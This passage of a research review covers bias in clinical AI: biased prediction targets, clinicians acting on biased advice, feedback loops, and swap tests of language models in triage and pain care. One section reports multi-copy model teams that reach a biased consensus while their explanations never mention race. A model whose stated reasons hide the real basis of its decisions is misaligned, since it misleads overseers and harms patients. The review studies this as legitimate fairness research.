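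The choice of label can also introduce bias. Zink and colleagues warn that including race may not help if the model predicts a biased label, such as recorded diagnoses of a disease that doctors miss more often in Black patients. The bowel cancer study reduced this risk by using cancer registries and death records as well as participants' own reports, although people who were never screened could still have had undetected cancers.

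### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and simpler formulas. According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, organisations that use these tools must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination.

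The rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex or another protected characteristic as an input, and then to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. This works better for the kidney formula than for the care-management algorithm. A hospital would have had to review that algorithm because it used age and sex, but none of its inputs would have pointed to race. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

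In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, reports that those parts had extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. In June 2026 the US health department announced that it would not enforce those parts but that "core protections remain in effect" (HHS, 2026). The rule's duties concerning decision tools therefore appear to still apply.

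### Do diverse teams build fairer models?

Norori and colleagues argue that a lack of diversity in engineering and biomedical teams can replicate unconscious bias. In a 2020 *Nature* article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course readings, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus made the stronger claim that the shortage of women and minorities in machine learning "directly contributes to the creation of unfair algorithms". Neither article tests the claim. Kusner and Loftus's example is face detection software that fails on Black people, probably because its training images were mostly of white people, and a team of any make-up could collect better images.

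In a 2020 experiment outside medicine, a team led by Bo Cowgill had about 400 engineers each build a model to predict people's performance in mathematics. The team found no evidence that engineers who were women or members of minorities built less biased models, and most of the bias came from the training data. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy.

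However, Cowgill's team told the engineers what to predict. A more diverse team could plausibly help most earlier, by choosing a different problem or noticing that cost is a poor measure of need, but the experiment did not test this. There are good reasons to hire fairly in any case, but a hospital should not accept the make-up of a developer's team as evidence that the developer's model is fair.

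### Finding and preventing a bad choice of target

The method that exposed bias in the care-management algorithm is simple enough for a hospital to repeat. An auditor groups patients by score and, within each group, compares subgroups on other measures of need, such as chronic illnesses, blood pressure or emergency visits. If one subgroup is consistently sicker at the same score, the model's target is probably a poor proxy for that subgroup's needs.

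The auditor should use several measures, because each has faults. A count of chronic illnesses leaves out any that doctors failed to diagnose. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true difference in the care-management study was larger than reported. Blood tests avoid some of this problem, but only for patients who were tested.

Before building a model, developers could write down what they want to know, which recorded quantity they will use instead, and how the two might differ between groups. For the care-management algorithm, the assumption that equally ill patients cost the same would have been easy to check. Developers could then train a model on each plausible target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, to see how much the choice of target affects who gets help.

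Patients may know about barriers that the records don't show, such as a journey to a clinic that they can't afford. Arias-Duart and colleagues recommend planning data collection with a diverse group from several disciplines, and Kusner and Loftus propose rotating panels that include people affected by algorithms. In KFF's *AI in Health Care* (2026), the emergency physician Uché Blackstock argues that communities should help govern the tools meant to serve them. These proposals are sensible, but the support for them comes from argument and examples, not from trials that compare models built with and without patients.

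There is better evidence for outside review, at least from this one case. Obermeyer and colleagues worked independently of the manufacturer and contacted it only after finishing their analysis. They could identify the cause because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, its target and data on the patients' later health. Most commercial algorithms are proprietary, and outsiders seldom get all four. A hospital buying a model could make access to this information a condition of the contract.

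## What happens when clinicians act on a biased model?

A clinical model usually gives advice, and a clinician decides what to do with it. Clinicians can correct a biased model's mistakes or copy them. They can also respond unequally to a model that treats everyone alike.

### When clinicians override alarms unequally

Suppose two groups each have 100 ill patients, and a model flags 90 of them in each group. Clinicians dismiss 10% of the flags in group A but 30% in group B, perhaps because they tend to doubt group B's symptoms. If they treat only the remaining flagged patients, 81 ill patients in group A get treatment and 63 in group B. The model misses 10% of the ill patients in each group, but 19% in group A and 37% in group B go untreated.

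This doesn't necessarily mean the model did harm. If clinicians found 70 of the ill patients in group A and 60 in group B before they had the model, both groups are now better off, although the gap has grown from 10 points to 18.

Clinicians can also close a gap between groups. For example, a model might miss 10 ill patients in group A and 20 in group B. If clinicians who know about this weakness recheck group B and find half of those 20, each group is left with 10 missed patients.

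Another gap can come from where hospitals install the model. Suppose that in both groups, clinicians find 60% of ill patients without the model and 80% with it. If 80% of group A but only 30% of group B attend clinics that have the model, clinicians will find 76% of the ill patients in group A and 66% in group B.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out when a model is certain not to widen the original gap, whichever recommendations clinicians override. The model's own gap must be no larger than the clinicians'. For every type of patient, it must also recommend treatment in the worse-served group at least as often as clinicians already treat that group, and in the better-served group no more often than they already do. A model that flags 90% of ill patients in both groups fails, because clinicians who followed it only for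 group A would find 90% of ill patients there and still 60% in group B. A model that flagged 65% in both groups could pass.

But the second model is worse than unaided clinicians at finding illness in group A, so the guarantee can require making diagnosis worse for one group to make the groups equal. In diagnosis, a hospital would usually do better to choose the first model and check how clinicians use it.

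The clearest evidence that people override algorithms unequally comes from courts. Ge and colleagues cite a Kentucky study in which judges overrode a risk tool's recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The medical evidence is weaker. Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, analysed 2.85 million computer alerts in primary care at a New York health system, of which clinicians acted on only 14.65%. After adjustment for the individual alert and clinician, there was no significant difference by patients' race. In an analysis adjusted for alert type, the odds of action were about 6% lower for women than for men. *Medication risk management and health equity in New Zealand general practice* also reports less action for women and no clear difference for Māori or Pasifika patients.

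In the New York study, medication alerts were less than half as likely for Black patients as for White patients, relative to preventive care alerts. Some differences of this kind may reflect medical need. The study also covered only alerts that appeared, so it can't show which patients should have triggered one but didn't.

### When clinicians follow biased advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The wrong suggestions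 were not aimed at any group of patients. But if a model's errors fall mainly on one subgroup, clinicians who defer to it will pass those errors on to the same patients.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested models they had deliberately biased. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients' breathing had failed because of pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw three cases with a standard model and three with a biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

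Unaided clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be biased by patients' demographics. The published figures describe overall accuracy, so they don't show how much the care of older and younger patients would have diverged.

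Biased advice can also create a disparity in clinicians' decisions where none existed. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion.

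Without AI advice, neither group of participants showed a significant bias. Some participants received recommendations from a language model that researchers had trained to recommend calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. Among clinicians who received this advice as an instruction, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. The summaries stated race openly, which may have made participants more careful to avoid bias, so the study can't rule out some bias without the advice.

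How much clinicians defer to AI advice varies a great deal between settings. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an October 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice.

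### A fair model that widened a gap

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested a model with similar accuracy on light and dark skin. They asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs, then showed them the model's suggestion and let them change their answers. Before seeing the suggestion, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were 5 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and primary care doctors' were 3 points less accurate.

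On the eight main diseases, the model's suggestions raised dermatologists' accuracy from 27% to 36% and primary care doctors' from 13% to 22%. But they also widened the gap in primary care doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin by 5 points. Since these doctors' overall accuracy rose by 9 points, their accuracy on dark skin probably improved too, but less than on light skin.

Groh and colleagues suggest that primary care doctors know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, so they have more trouble judging a model's suggestion. The gap did not widen significantly for dermatologists. However, the difference between the two kinds of doctor could be due to chance when the researchers counted only leading diagnoses, though probably not when they counted every diagnosis a doctor listed. The doctors saw only photographs, and might do better with the patient in the room.

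A smaller 2025 trial had a more encouraging result. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 American doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. They decided on the patient's care, then reconsidered their decisions after reading a language model's advice. Their decisions became more accurate, and the researchers found no new or wider racial gap. With only about 25 doctors per video, the researchers could easily have missed a modest gap.

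### When decisions become the next labels

Hospitals may retrain a model on recent records, which include decisions that the previous model influenced. Suppose the hospital in the first example records patients as ill only if clinicians accept the alarms about them. Each new model learns to flag patients like those recorded as ill, and clinicians keep dismissing 10% of alarms in group A and 30% in group B. The table shows the results for every 100 ill patients.

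| Model | Flagged, group A | Treated, group A | Flagged, group B | Treated, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 81 | 90 | 63 |
| Second | 81 | 73 | 63 | 44 |
| Third | 73 | 66 | 44 | 31 |

The gap in treatment grows from 18 points to 35, although the clinicians' behaviour never changes. As with undertesting, an audit based on the recorded labels would not reveal the problem.

The gap doesn't have to keep growing. If half the ill patients whom clinicians miss later return and get a diagnosis, the number flagged settles at about 91 in group A and 77 in group B. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) similarly notes that a vicious cycle depends on how decisions affect patients and which outcomes the hospital observes.

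Decisions can also change who is in the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a "sampling feedback loop", in which a group supplies fewer and fewer cases and may eventually disappear from the training data. This could happen if patients who receive poor care stop coming to the hospital.

Treatment can distort the labels even when every diagnosis is correct. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, point out that most prediction models learn from data in which some patients have already had the treatment that the model is supposed to guide. Suppose untreated patients in two groups have a 20% risk of death, and treatment halves it. If doctors treat 80% of group A and 20% of group B, the recorded death rates will be 12% and 18%. A model trained on these records might rate group A as lower risk, and doctors who relied on it could withdraw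 the treatment that had lowered the group's death rate.

### Why a good AUC can hide harm

Testing a model on its own cannot show how clinicians will respond to it. Groh and colleagues' model would have passed a test for equal accuracy across skin tones. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking a model's accuracy again after a hospital starts using it may not help either.

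In their example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and decides to reserve it for those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because they die sooner, even though their tumours respond to it better than slow-growing ones do. With invented numbers, suppose each type of tumour affects 100 patients. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive either way. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

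The same thing could happen in the earlier melanoma example, if clinicians withheld treatment from Black patients because an accurate model predicted poor survival.

Calibration would get worse in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But calibration can also get worse when a model helps patients. If doctors use a model's predictions to prevent heart attacks, the predicted risks will turn out too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed anyone's outcome.

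The best test of a model's effects is a trial in which researchers randomly assign clinicians or clinics to work with or without it, then compare treatment and health within each patient subgroup. Experiments with written cases are cheaper and can show whether clinicians defer to the model, but they can't show whether patients recover.

After introducing a model, a hospital can log each alarm, the patient's subgroup, the clinician's response and what happened next. The outcome helps show whether a clinician who overrode an alarm was right to do so. These logs can contain too few alarms for some subgroups to reveal a difference in how clinicians respond. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers, of which about 2,300 were for white patients, seven for Asian patients and two for Black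 patients. Clinicians accepted 63% of the alerts for white patients and both alerts for Black patients, but a sample of two is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 16% to 100%.

Alarm logs also leave out patients whom the model never flagged and patients at clinics that don't use it. To include them, the hospital should start monitoring all its patients' outcomes before it introduces the model, for example by counting how many people in each subgroup are diagnosed late.

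### Do explanations, wording and training help?

Explanations have done little to protect clinicians from biased advice. Jabbour and colleagues gave about half of their participants heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Some showed it using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. With the biased models, the heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points of lost accuracy, Healthcare Dive reports, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations may not add much to good advice either. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, an increase that could be due to chance.

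Changing the wording looks more promising. Adam and colleagues showed some participants a description ("flagged for risk of violence") instead of an instruction to call the police. An instruction from the biased model multiplied the odds that clinicians would call the police by 2.82. With descriptions, neither the biased model's flags nor the man's race or religion significantly affected the decision.

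Descriptive wording may also lead clinicians to ignore good advice. With the unbiased model, changing from instructions to descriptions reduced the effect on clinicians' odds from 2.74 to 1.57. Groh and colleagues saw a similar problem when they moved the button that made the model's suggestion a doctor's leading diagnosis. With the button at the bottom of the list instead of the top, doctors used it 9 percentage points less often, and the accuracy of their leading diagnoses was 12 points lower among dermatologists and 7 points lower among primary care doctors. Wording and layout that discourage clinicians from deferring to the model are therefore most useful when a hospital has reason to distrust it.

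There is less evidence about training. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had received AI training diagnosed cases with a language model's help. Those who received some flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those who received only correct advice. Training did not fully protect them, but the trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether training reduced the harm.

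*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends that clinicians assess the patient before they look at the AI's advice, and practise on simulated cases that include deliberate AI errors. The simulated practice seems worth testing. Assessing the patient first is not enough by itself, because the doctors in Groh and colleagues' experiment did so and the gap still widened.

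A hospital could also hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with emergency department records from Boston and Nashville, using a second model to decide which predictions to hide. When the first model was more accurate than clinicians, this arrangement performed better than clinicians alone and was at least as fair. When clinicians were more accurate, their unaided decisions were at least as fair. The study involved no real clinicians, and the simulation assumed that clinicians would accept every warning about certain patients, such as elderly people, and 20% of warnings about the rest. If the second model hid more predictions for one subgroup, clinicians would get less help with those patients, so a trial would also need to count hidden predictions by subgroup.

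## How do the three kinds of bias appear in language models?

A language model learns by predicting hidden or upcoming words in an enormous collection of text. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. Users then give the model written instructions, called a prompt. The model can judge how urgently a patient needs care or suggest a painkiller, even if nobody trained it for that task.

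### Where the three kinds fit

Data-driven bias is harder to find in language models because nobody can count the patients in the training data. Textbooks, case reports and online discussions all describe patients, some invented and some repeated many times. Large image collections are little better documented. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed datasets with a total of 74 million medical images. The only demographic information in the largest dataset is patients' ages, and the next two, which together hold 40 million images, have none. An auditor therefore can't compare a subgroup's share of the training data with its share of a hospital's patients.

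A language model's training labels are mostly text that people wrote. When a model learns to continue a doctor's note, the correct answer is whatever the doctor wrote next, so clinicians' opinions enter the model without anyone choosing them as labels. This is human bias, but it is doubtful whether it counts as label bias. Calling a patient "difficult" is unfair to the patient, but the word is still the correct label if the doctor wrote it. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that such words can also mislead a trained model when they appear in a new patient's notes.

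Bias from ratings is the hardest to classify. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. If they prefer answers that recommend more tests for one group, their preference is human bias. But the ratings are also training data, and their effect depends on how much weight the developer gives them, which is part of the algorithm. A prompt changes the answers without changing the training data or the model, so it is probably best treated as a human choice, like a decision threshold.

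### The swap test

The main test for bias is to give a model the same case twice, changing only the description of the patient, for example from a white man to a Black man. If the answers differ consistently, the description must be the cause. The test doesn't require access to the training data.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested five models on 9,346 cases based on emergency visits to a Boston hospital. They swapped each patient's sex and first name and asked the models for a triage rating from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The swap changed the rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

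These percentages are a poor measure of bias because language models often choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. The researchers also tested the cases with the name, age and sex removed, which should have made the two versions of each case virtually identical. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, still gave different ratings in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 12.0% when the descriptions differed.

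With the descriptions included, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent than the man in about 8% of pairs and the man less urgent than the woman in about 4%. For chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. With the descriptions removed, it rated women and men less urgent equally often. Gemini-3-Flash also tended to rate women less urgent, but less strongly. Two other models showed no clear tendency, and the fifth tended slightly to rate men less urgent.

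A swap test can't show where such a tendency came from, because the result would be the same whether DeepSeek-V3.1 learned it from notes that play down women's chest pain, from its developer's ratings, or from a training procedure that exaggerated a small difference in the text.

It also cannot show whether a difference is medically justified. A man and a woman of the same age with the same symptoms may have different risks of a heart attack, so an ideal model might rate them differently. To settle the question, researchers need to know what happened to the patients. In *EQUITRIAGE*, men and women to whom DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same rating were admitted to hospital at almost the same rate, and the largest gap was 1.3 percentage points. This is only weak reassurance, because a net change in 4% of pairs would hardly affect admission rates.

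A model can also pass the test and still serve a group badly. If it has never learned what a certain rash looks like on dark skin, it will make the same mistake whether or not the notes mention the patient's race.

### Pain: little sign of the human pattern

Clinicians in the United States undertreat pain in Black patients, so a model that learned from medical text might do the same. Q-Pain (2021) used a set of written cases to test two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and found that they treated patients differently by race and gender.

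Newer models do much better. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) used six cases of their own to test 17 models, and 50 cases from Q-Pain to test 14 of those models. They described each patient as a man or a woman of one of four races. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the Q-Pain cases, average pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

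The findings on opioids are less certain. The expert who wrote the 50 Q-Pain cases recommended an opioid in every one, and many of the models almost always did too, which left little room for a difference to appear. The models also gave short answers to tidy cases, and might behave differently with a long, messy patient record.

How researchers describe patients can determine the result of a bias test. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain score, and the models mostly copied it, so the test couldn't have revealed any bias. In another version, the researchers gave patients names but didn't state their race. One model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than white men's. Almost all of this difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other white man, Todd Walsh, had ratings similar to everyone else's. If the researchers had used only one name per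 group, they might have mistaken the effect of a name for racial bias.

### Triage: a shift towards Black patients

In emergency triage, several models have rated Black patients as more urgent than white patients with the same symptoms. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 120 cases from the Boston hospital's records. Working alone, the models rated the Black and white versions of a case differently in 6% to 11% of comparisons. When the ratings differed, the models rated the Black version as more urgent 2.4 to 9 times as often as the white version.

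Developers sometimes have several copies of a model discuss a case, hoping they will correct each other's mistakes. The researchers tried this with teams of five copies in four arrangements. The copies could read every copy's answers, read only their two neighbours' answers, pass answers along a chain, or communicate through a central copy. The researchers ran each arrangement three times with each of five models, for a total of 60 runs. In 57 runs, the teams rated the Black versions more urgent on average, and the other three showed no difference.

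Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering" because a biased decision ends up looking like a neutral consensus. In one case, three of the five copies at first rated the Black version a level more urgent than the white version. The other two gave both versions the same rating, but changed their ratings after one round of discussion. Anyone who read only the Black patient's record would have seen five copies agree on a plausible rating. When the researchers asked two of the models to explain their ratings, none of the 1,983 explanations from pairs with different final ratings mentioned race.

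The differences were small. The largest average gap was 0.069 of a triage level, equivalent to moving about 7 in every 100 Black patients up one level. The 60 runs also used the same 120 cases, so their results are far from independent. Wang and colleagues add that every model had at least one arrangement that widened its gap or left it unchanged, but some of the increases were tiny. In one, the gap grew from 0.044 to 0.047, a difference of one decision in 360.

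A larger test from 2025 found a similar shift. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Omar and colleagues collected over 1.7 million answers from nine models about 1,000 emergency cases. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

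### Why don't the models simply favour the majority?

Standard training neglects small groups, which explains why a model might be less accurate for a minority, but not why its errors would consistently give that minority more urgent care. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the models' ratings were about as close to the hospital's own ratings for the Black versions as for the white versions. Women are not a small group, yet two of the models in *EQUITRIAGE* tended to rate them as less urgent than men.

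The models don't seem to be copying triage nurses either. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes a study of 5.3 million emergency visits in which staff gave Black patients too low a priority about 19% more often than they did white patients.

Ratings might explain the shift, if they teach models to be especially careful when a prompt mentions race. The pain study offers some support. Six differences were significant when the researchers corrected only for comparisons within each model. All six favoured Black patients and appeared when the cases stated the patient's race. The general tendency was weaker when the cases gave only a name. But Young and Matthews did not test this explanation, which would require comparing the same model before and after its training on ratings. The original training text could also be responsible, for example if it often describes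 Black patients as seriously ill.

If ratings are the cause, models may be careful only when race is obvious. In 2024 a team led by Valentin Hofmann found that language models made racist decisions about people based on their dialect alone.

A shift in a minority's favour can still do harm. When an emergency department is full, moving one patient up the queue makes someone else wait longer. Extra care doesn't always help the patient who receives it, either. In the test by Omar and colleagues, the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other patients, although the clinical details were the same.

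### Did the model inherit the bias or add it?

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tried to separate inherited bias from added bias. ClinicalBERT, a 2019 model that fills in hidden words, suits this purpose because researchers can obtain the hospital notes it learned from and its developers did not train it on ratings.

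Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, such as "The patient requested not to unwrap", added a race and sex to each, and measured the probability the model gave the key word. Soetan then checked how often that word appeared in the notes of each racial group. If the racial difference in the model's probabilities was in the same direction as the difference in the notes, Soetan counted it as inherited, and otherwise as added by the model. For example, "requested" appeared 8.46 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 4.49 times in white patients' notes, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black patients than for white men.

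By this method, 21 of 32 differences contradicted the notes. Soetan concludes that the model itself produced most of the bias, and that rebalancing its training data would probably not be enough to remove it.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. If the model's differences had nothing to do with the notes, about 16 of the 32 would contradict the notes by chance, and 21 is not far above that. The audit reports only 17 differences as statistically significant, so the 32 seem to include some that were not. Some of the word counts must also be tiny. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, which suggests that a single use of a word could change the rate by that much. Soetan also acknowledges that the audit used overall word frequencies, which don't show how likely a word is in a particular sentence.

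Even when a model really contradicts its training text, it may not be amplifying bias. "Refused" was about twice as common in Black patients' notes as in white patients' notes, but the model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for white men. It reversed the difference in the text instead of exaggerating it.

### Models that read images and text

*Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes two main types of model that combine images with text. One matches images with written descriptions, and the other answers questions about images. A matching model can learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, so nobody has to label the images separately. But because the reports serve as labels, the model can still pick up label bias from the radiologists.

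*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with radiologists on chest X-rays from several countries. The models underdiagnosed disadvantaged groups more than the radiologists did, especially people who belonged to two such groups, such as Black women. The shift in triage was in the opposite direction, so shifts in favour of Black patients may be specific to tasks where a model reads the patient's race in words.

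The two kinds of evidence are not directly comparable, though. A patient's race is harder to change in an X-ray than in a sentence, so Yang, Liu and colleagues had to compare different patients. Some of the gap could come from differences in their illnesses or scan quality.

### What prompts can do

The most obvious remedy is to tell the model to be fair. The table shows how four prompts affected the five models in *EQUITRIAGE*. Each figure is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which the man did, so 1 means both happened equally often.

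| Model | Standard prompt | Told to ignore demographics | Name, age and sex removed | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.15 | 2.12 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to ignore demographics made almost no difference. Removing the demographic details worked because the model could no longer tell the two versions apart. The 1.22 for Gemini-3-Flash comes from fewer than 50 pairs and could easily be due to chance. Without the details, all five models agreed less well with the hospital's ratings, perhaps because age matters in triage. In real records, a patient's medicines or medical history can still reveal their sex.

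Step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement with the hospital's ratings even more. Gemini-3-Flash reached a perfect 1.00 only because it put 93% of patients in the most urgent category, which would make triage pointless.

Step-by-step reasoning appeared to work much better in radiology. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* describes a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. A basic prompt produced ten significant differences in accuracy between groups, while step-by-step reasoning produced none and did not significantly change overall accuracy. A prompt that helps with one task may therefore do harm in another, so a hospital has to test it on the task it will be used for.

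Prompts were no more reliable when copies of a model worked in teams. Wang and colleagues told the system to be fair when it combined the copies' answers into a final decision, and separately tried deleting every mention of race at that stage. Neither changed the gap by more than about 0.02 of a level, because the copies' earlier ratings already contained it. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and arrangement.

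### What further training can do

Further training on the task itself looks more promising. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on children's emergency visits. They added one line to each case, such as the child's race, the family's insurance or how busy the department was, and told the models to ignore such details. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, still changed its rating 16.0% of the time, but only 5.3% of the time after further training on triage cases.

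The trained model still used the extra line, giving a more urgent rating every time the line described the child having a seizure. Larger models and medical models were not reliably better. GPT-OSS-120B, which is much larger, and MedGemma-27B-IT, which is designed for medicine, both changed their ratings 41% of the time.

These figures overstate the effect of race, because the comparison case had no added line. In the trained model, adding "White" changed 4.8% of ratings and adding "Black" changed 4.3%, so most of the effect came from adding any line. Much of the training data used nurses' ratings, so a model could learn to ignore the word "Black" and still copy nurses' mistakes about Black children from other details in the notes, and this test would not detect it.

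### Testing the whole system

A hospital needs to test the exact system it plans to use, because small technical changes can alter the advice. In the pain study, a copy of Gemma 3 on the researchers' computer recommended the higher opioid dose for white men in 6% of answers. Another copy, which a company ran on its servers at higher numerical precision, did so in 31%. Across all the models, the figure ranged from 6% to 93%. In these cases, a patient's treatment would have depended far more on which system the hospital used than on the patient's race or sex.

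If the system is a team of models, the hospital should run the whole team on each version of a case and compare the final decisions. Wang and colleagues also built this comparison into the team by giving each of the five copies of a model a different version of the same patient. When all the copies could read each other's answers, the gap between the copies given a Black patient and those given a white patient shrank by 67% to 94%. When the copies worked in a chain, the gap grew in three of the five models tested.

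Leaving race out of the case from the beginning was simpler and worked at least as well. There was no gap, since there was only one version to rate, and accuracy hardly changed. But this would not help if a model could infer a patient's race from the rest of the record.

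## Can an auditor find out which source caused a gap?

Changing the race or sex in a patient's description can show that a language model reacts to it, but not how the model learned to do so. Auditors of other clinical models face the same difficulty. They can often narrow down the cause of a gap between groups, but rarely from the training data alone, because different causes can produce identical records.

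### Three links between a group and a label

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues start by defining an unbiased set of medical images. Each image contains signs of disease, *d*, and signs of the patient's group, *g*, such as the anatomy that reveals sex. The set is unbiased if the signs of group add nothing to what the signs of disease reveal about the label, *y*:

p(*y* | *d*, *g*) = p(*y* | *d*)

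In a network trained on such images, signs of a patient's group do not help predict the label unless the group is linked to the disease or its labelling in one of three ways. The disease may be more common in one group (a prevalence disparity), it may look different there (a presentation disparity), or doctors may label that group by a different standard (an annotation disparity). Jones and colleagues give a fair and an unfair example of each.

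| What differs between groups | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common cancer appears to be in each racial group |
| How the disease looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | One region refers patients for ultrasound later, so their disease looks more advanced |
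| How doctors or software label it | Doctors consider age when deciding whether a patient has osteoporosis or a similar disease | Software extracts labels less accurately from Spanish reports than from English ones |

Jones and Glocker suggest judging whether a link is fair by imagining an unbiased hospital and asking whether the link would still exist there. They accordingly treat the fairest model as the one that would perform best if every unfair link disappeared. This is a useful rule of thumb, but real hospitals are biased. Late referral in one region will probably continue after a hospital adopts the model, and a model that doesn't account for it could be wrong about the hospital's actual patients.

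The right repair depends on which source caused the gap. If a link is fair, standard training is suitable, and the hospital may want to give the model the patient's age or sex. Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy for unfair differences in how a disease looks, apart from collecting better data, but rebalancing or relabelling may correct the other unfair links.

### Why the records can't decide

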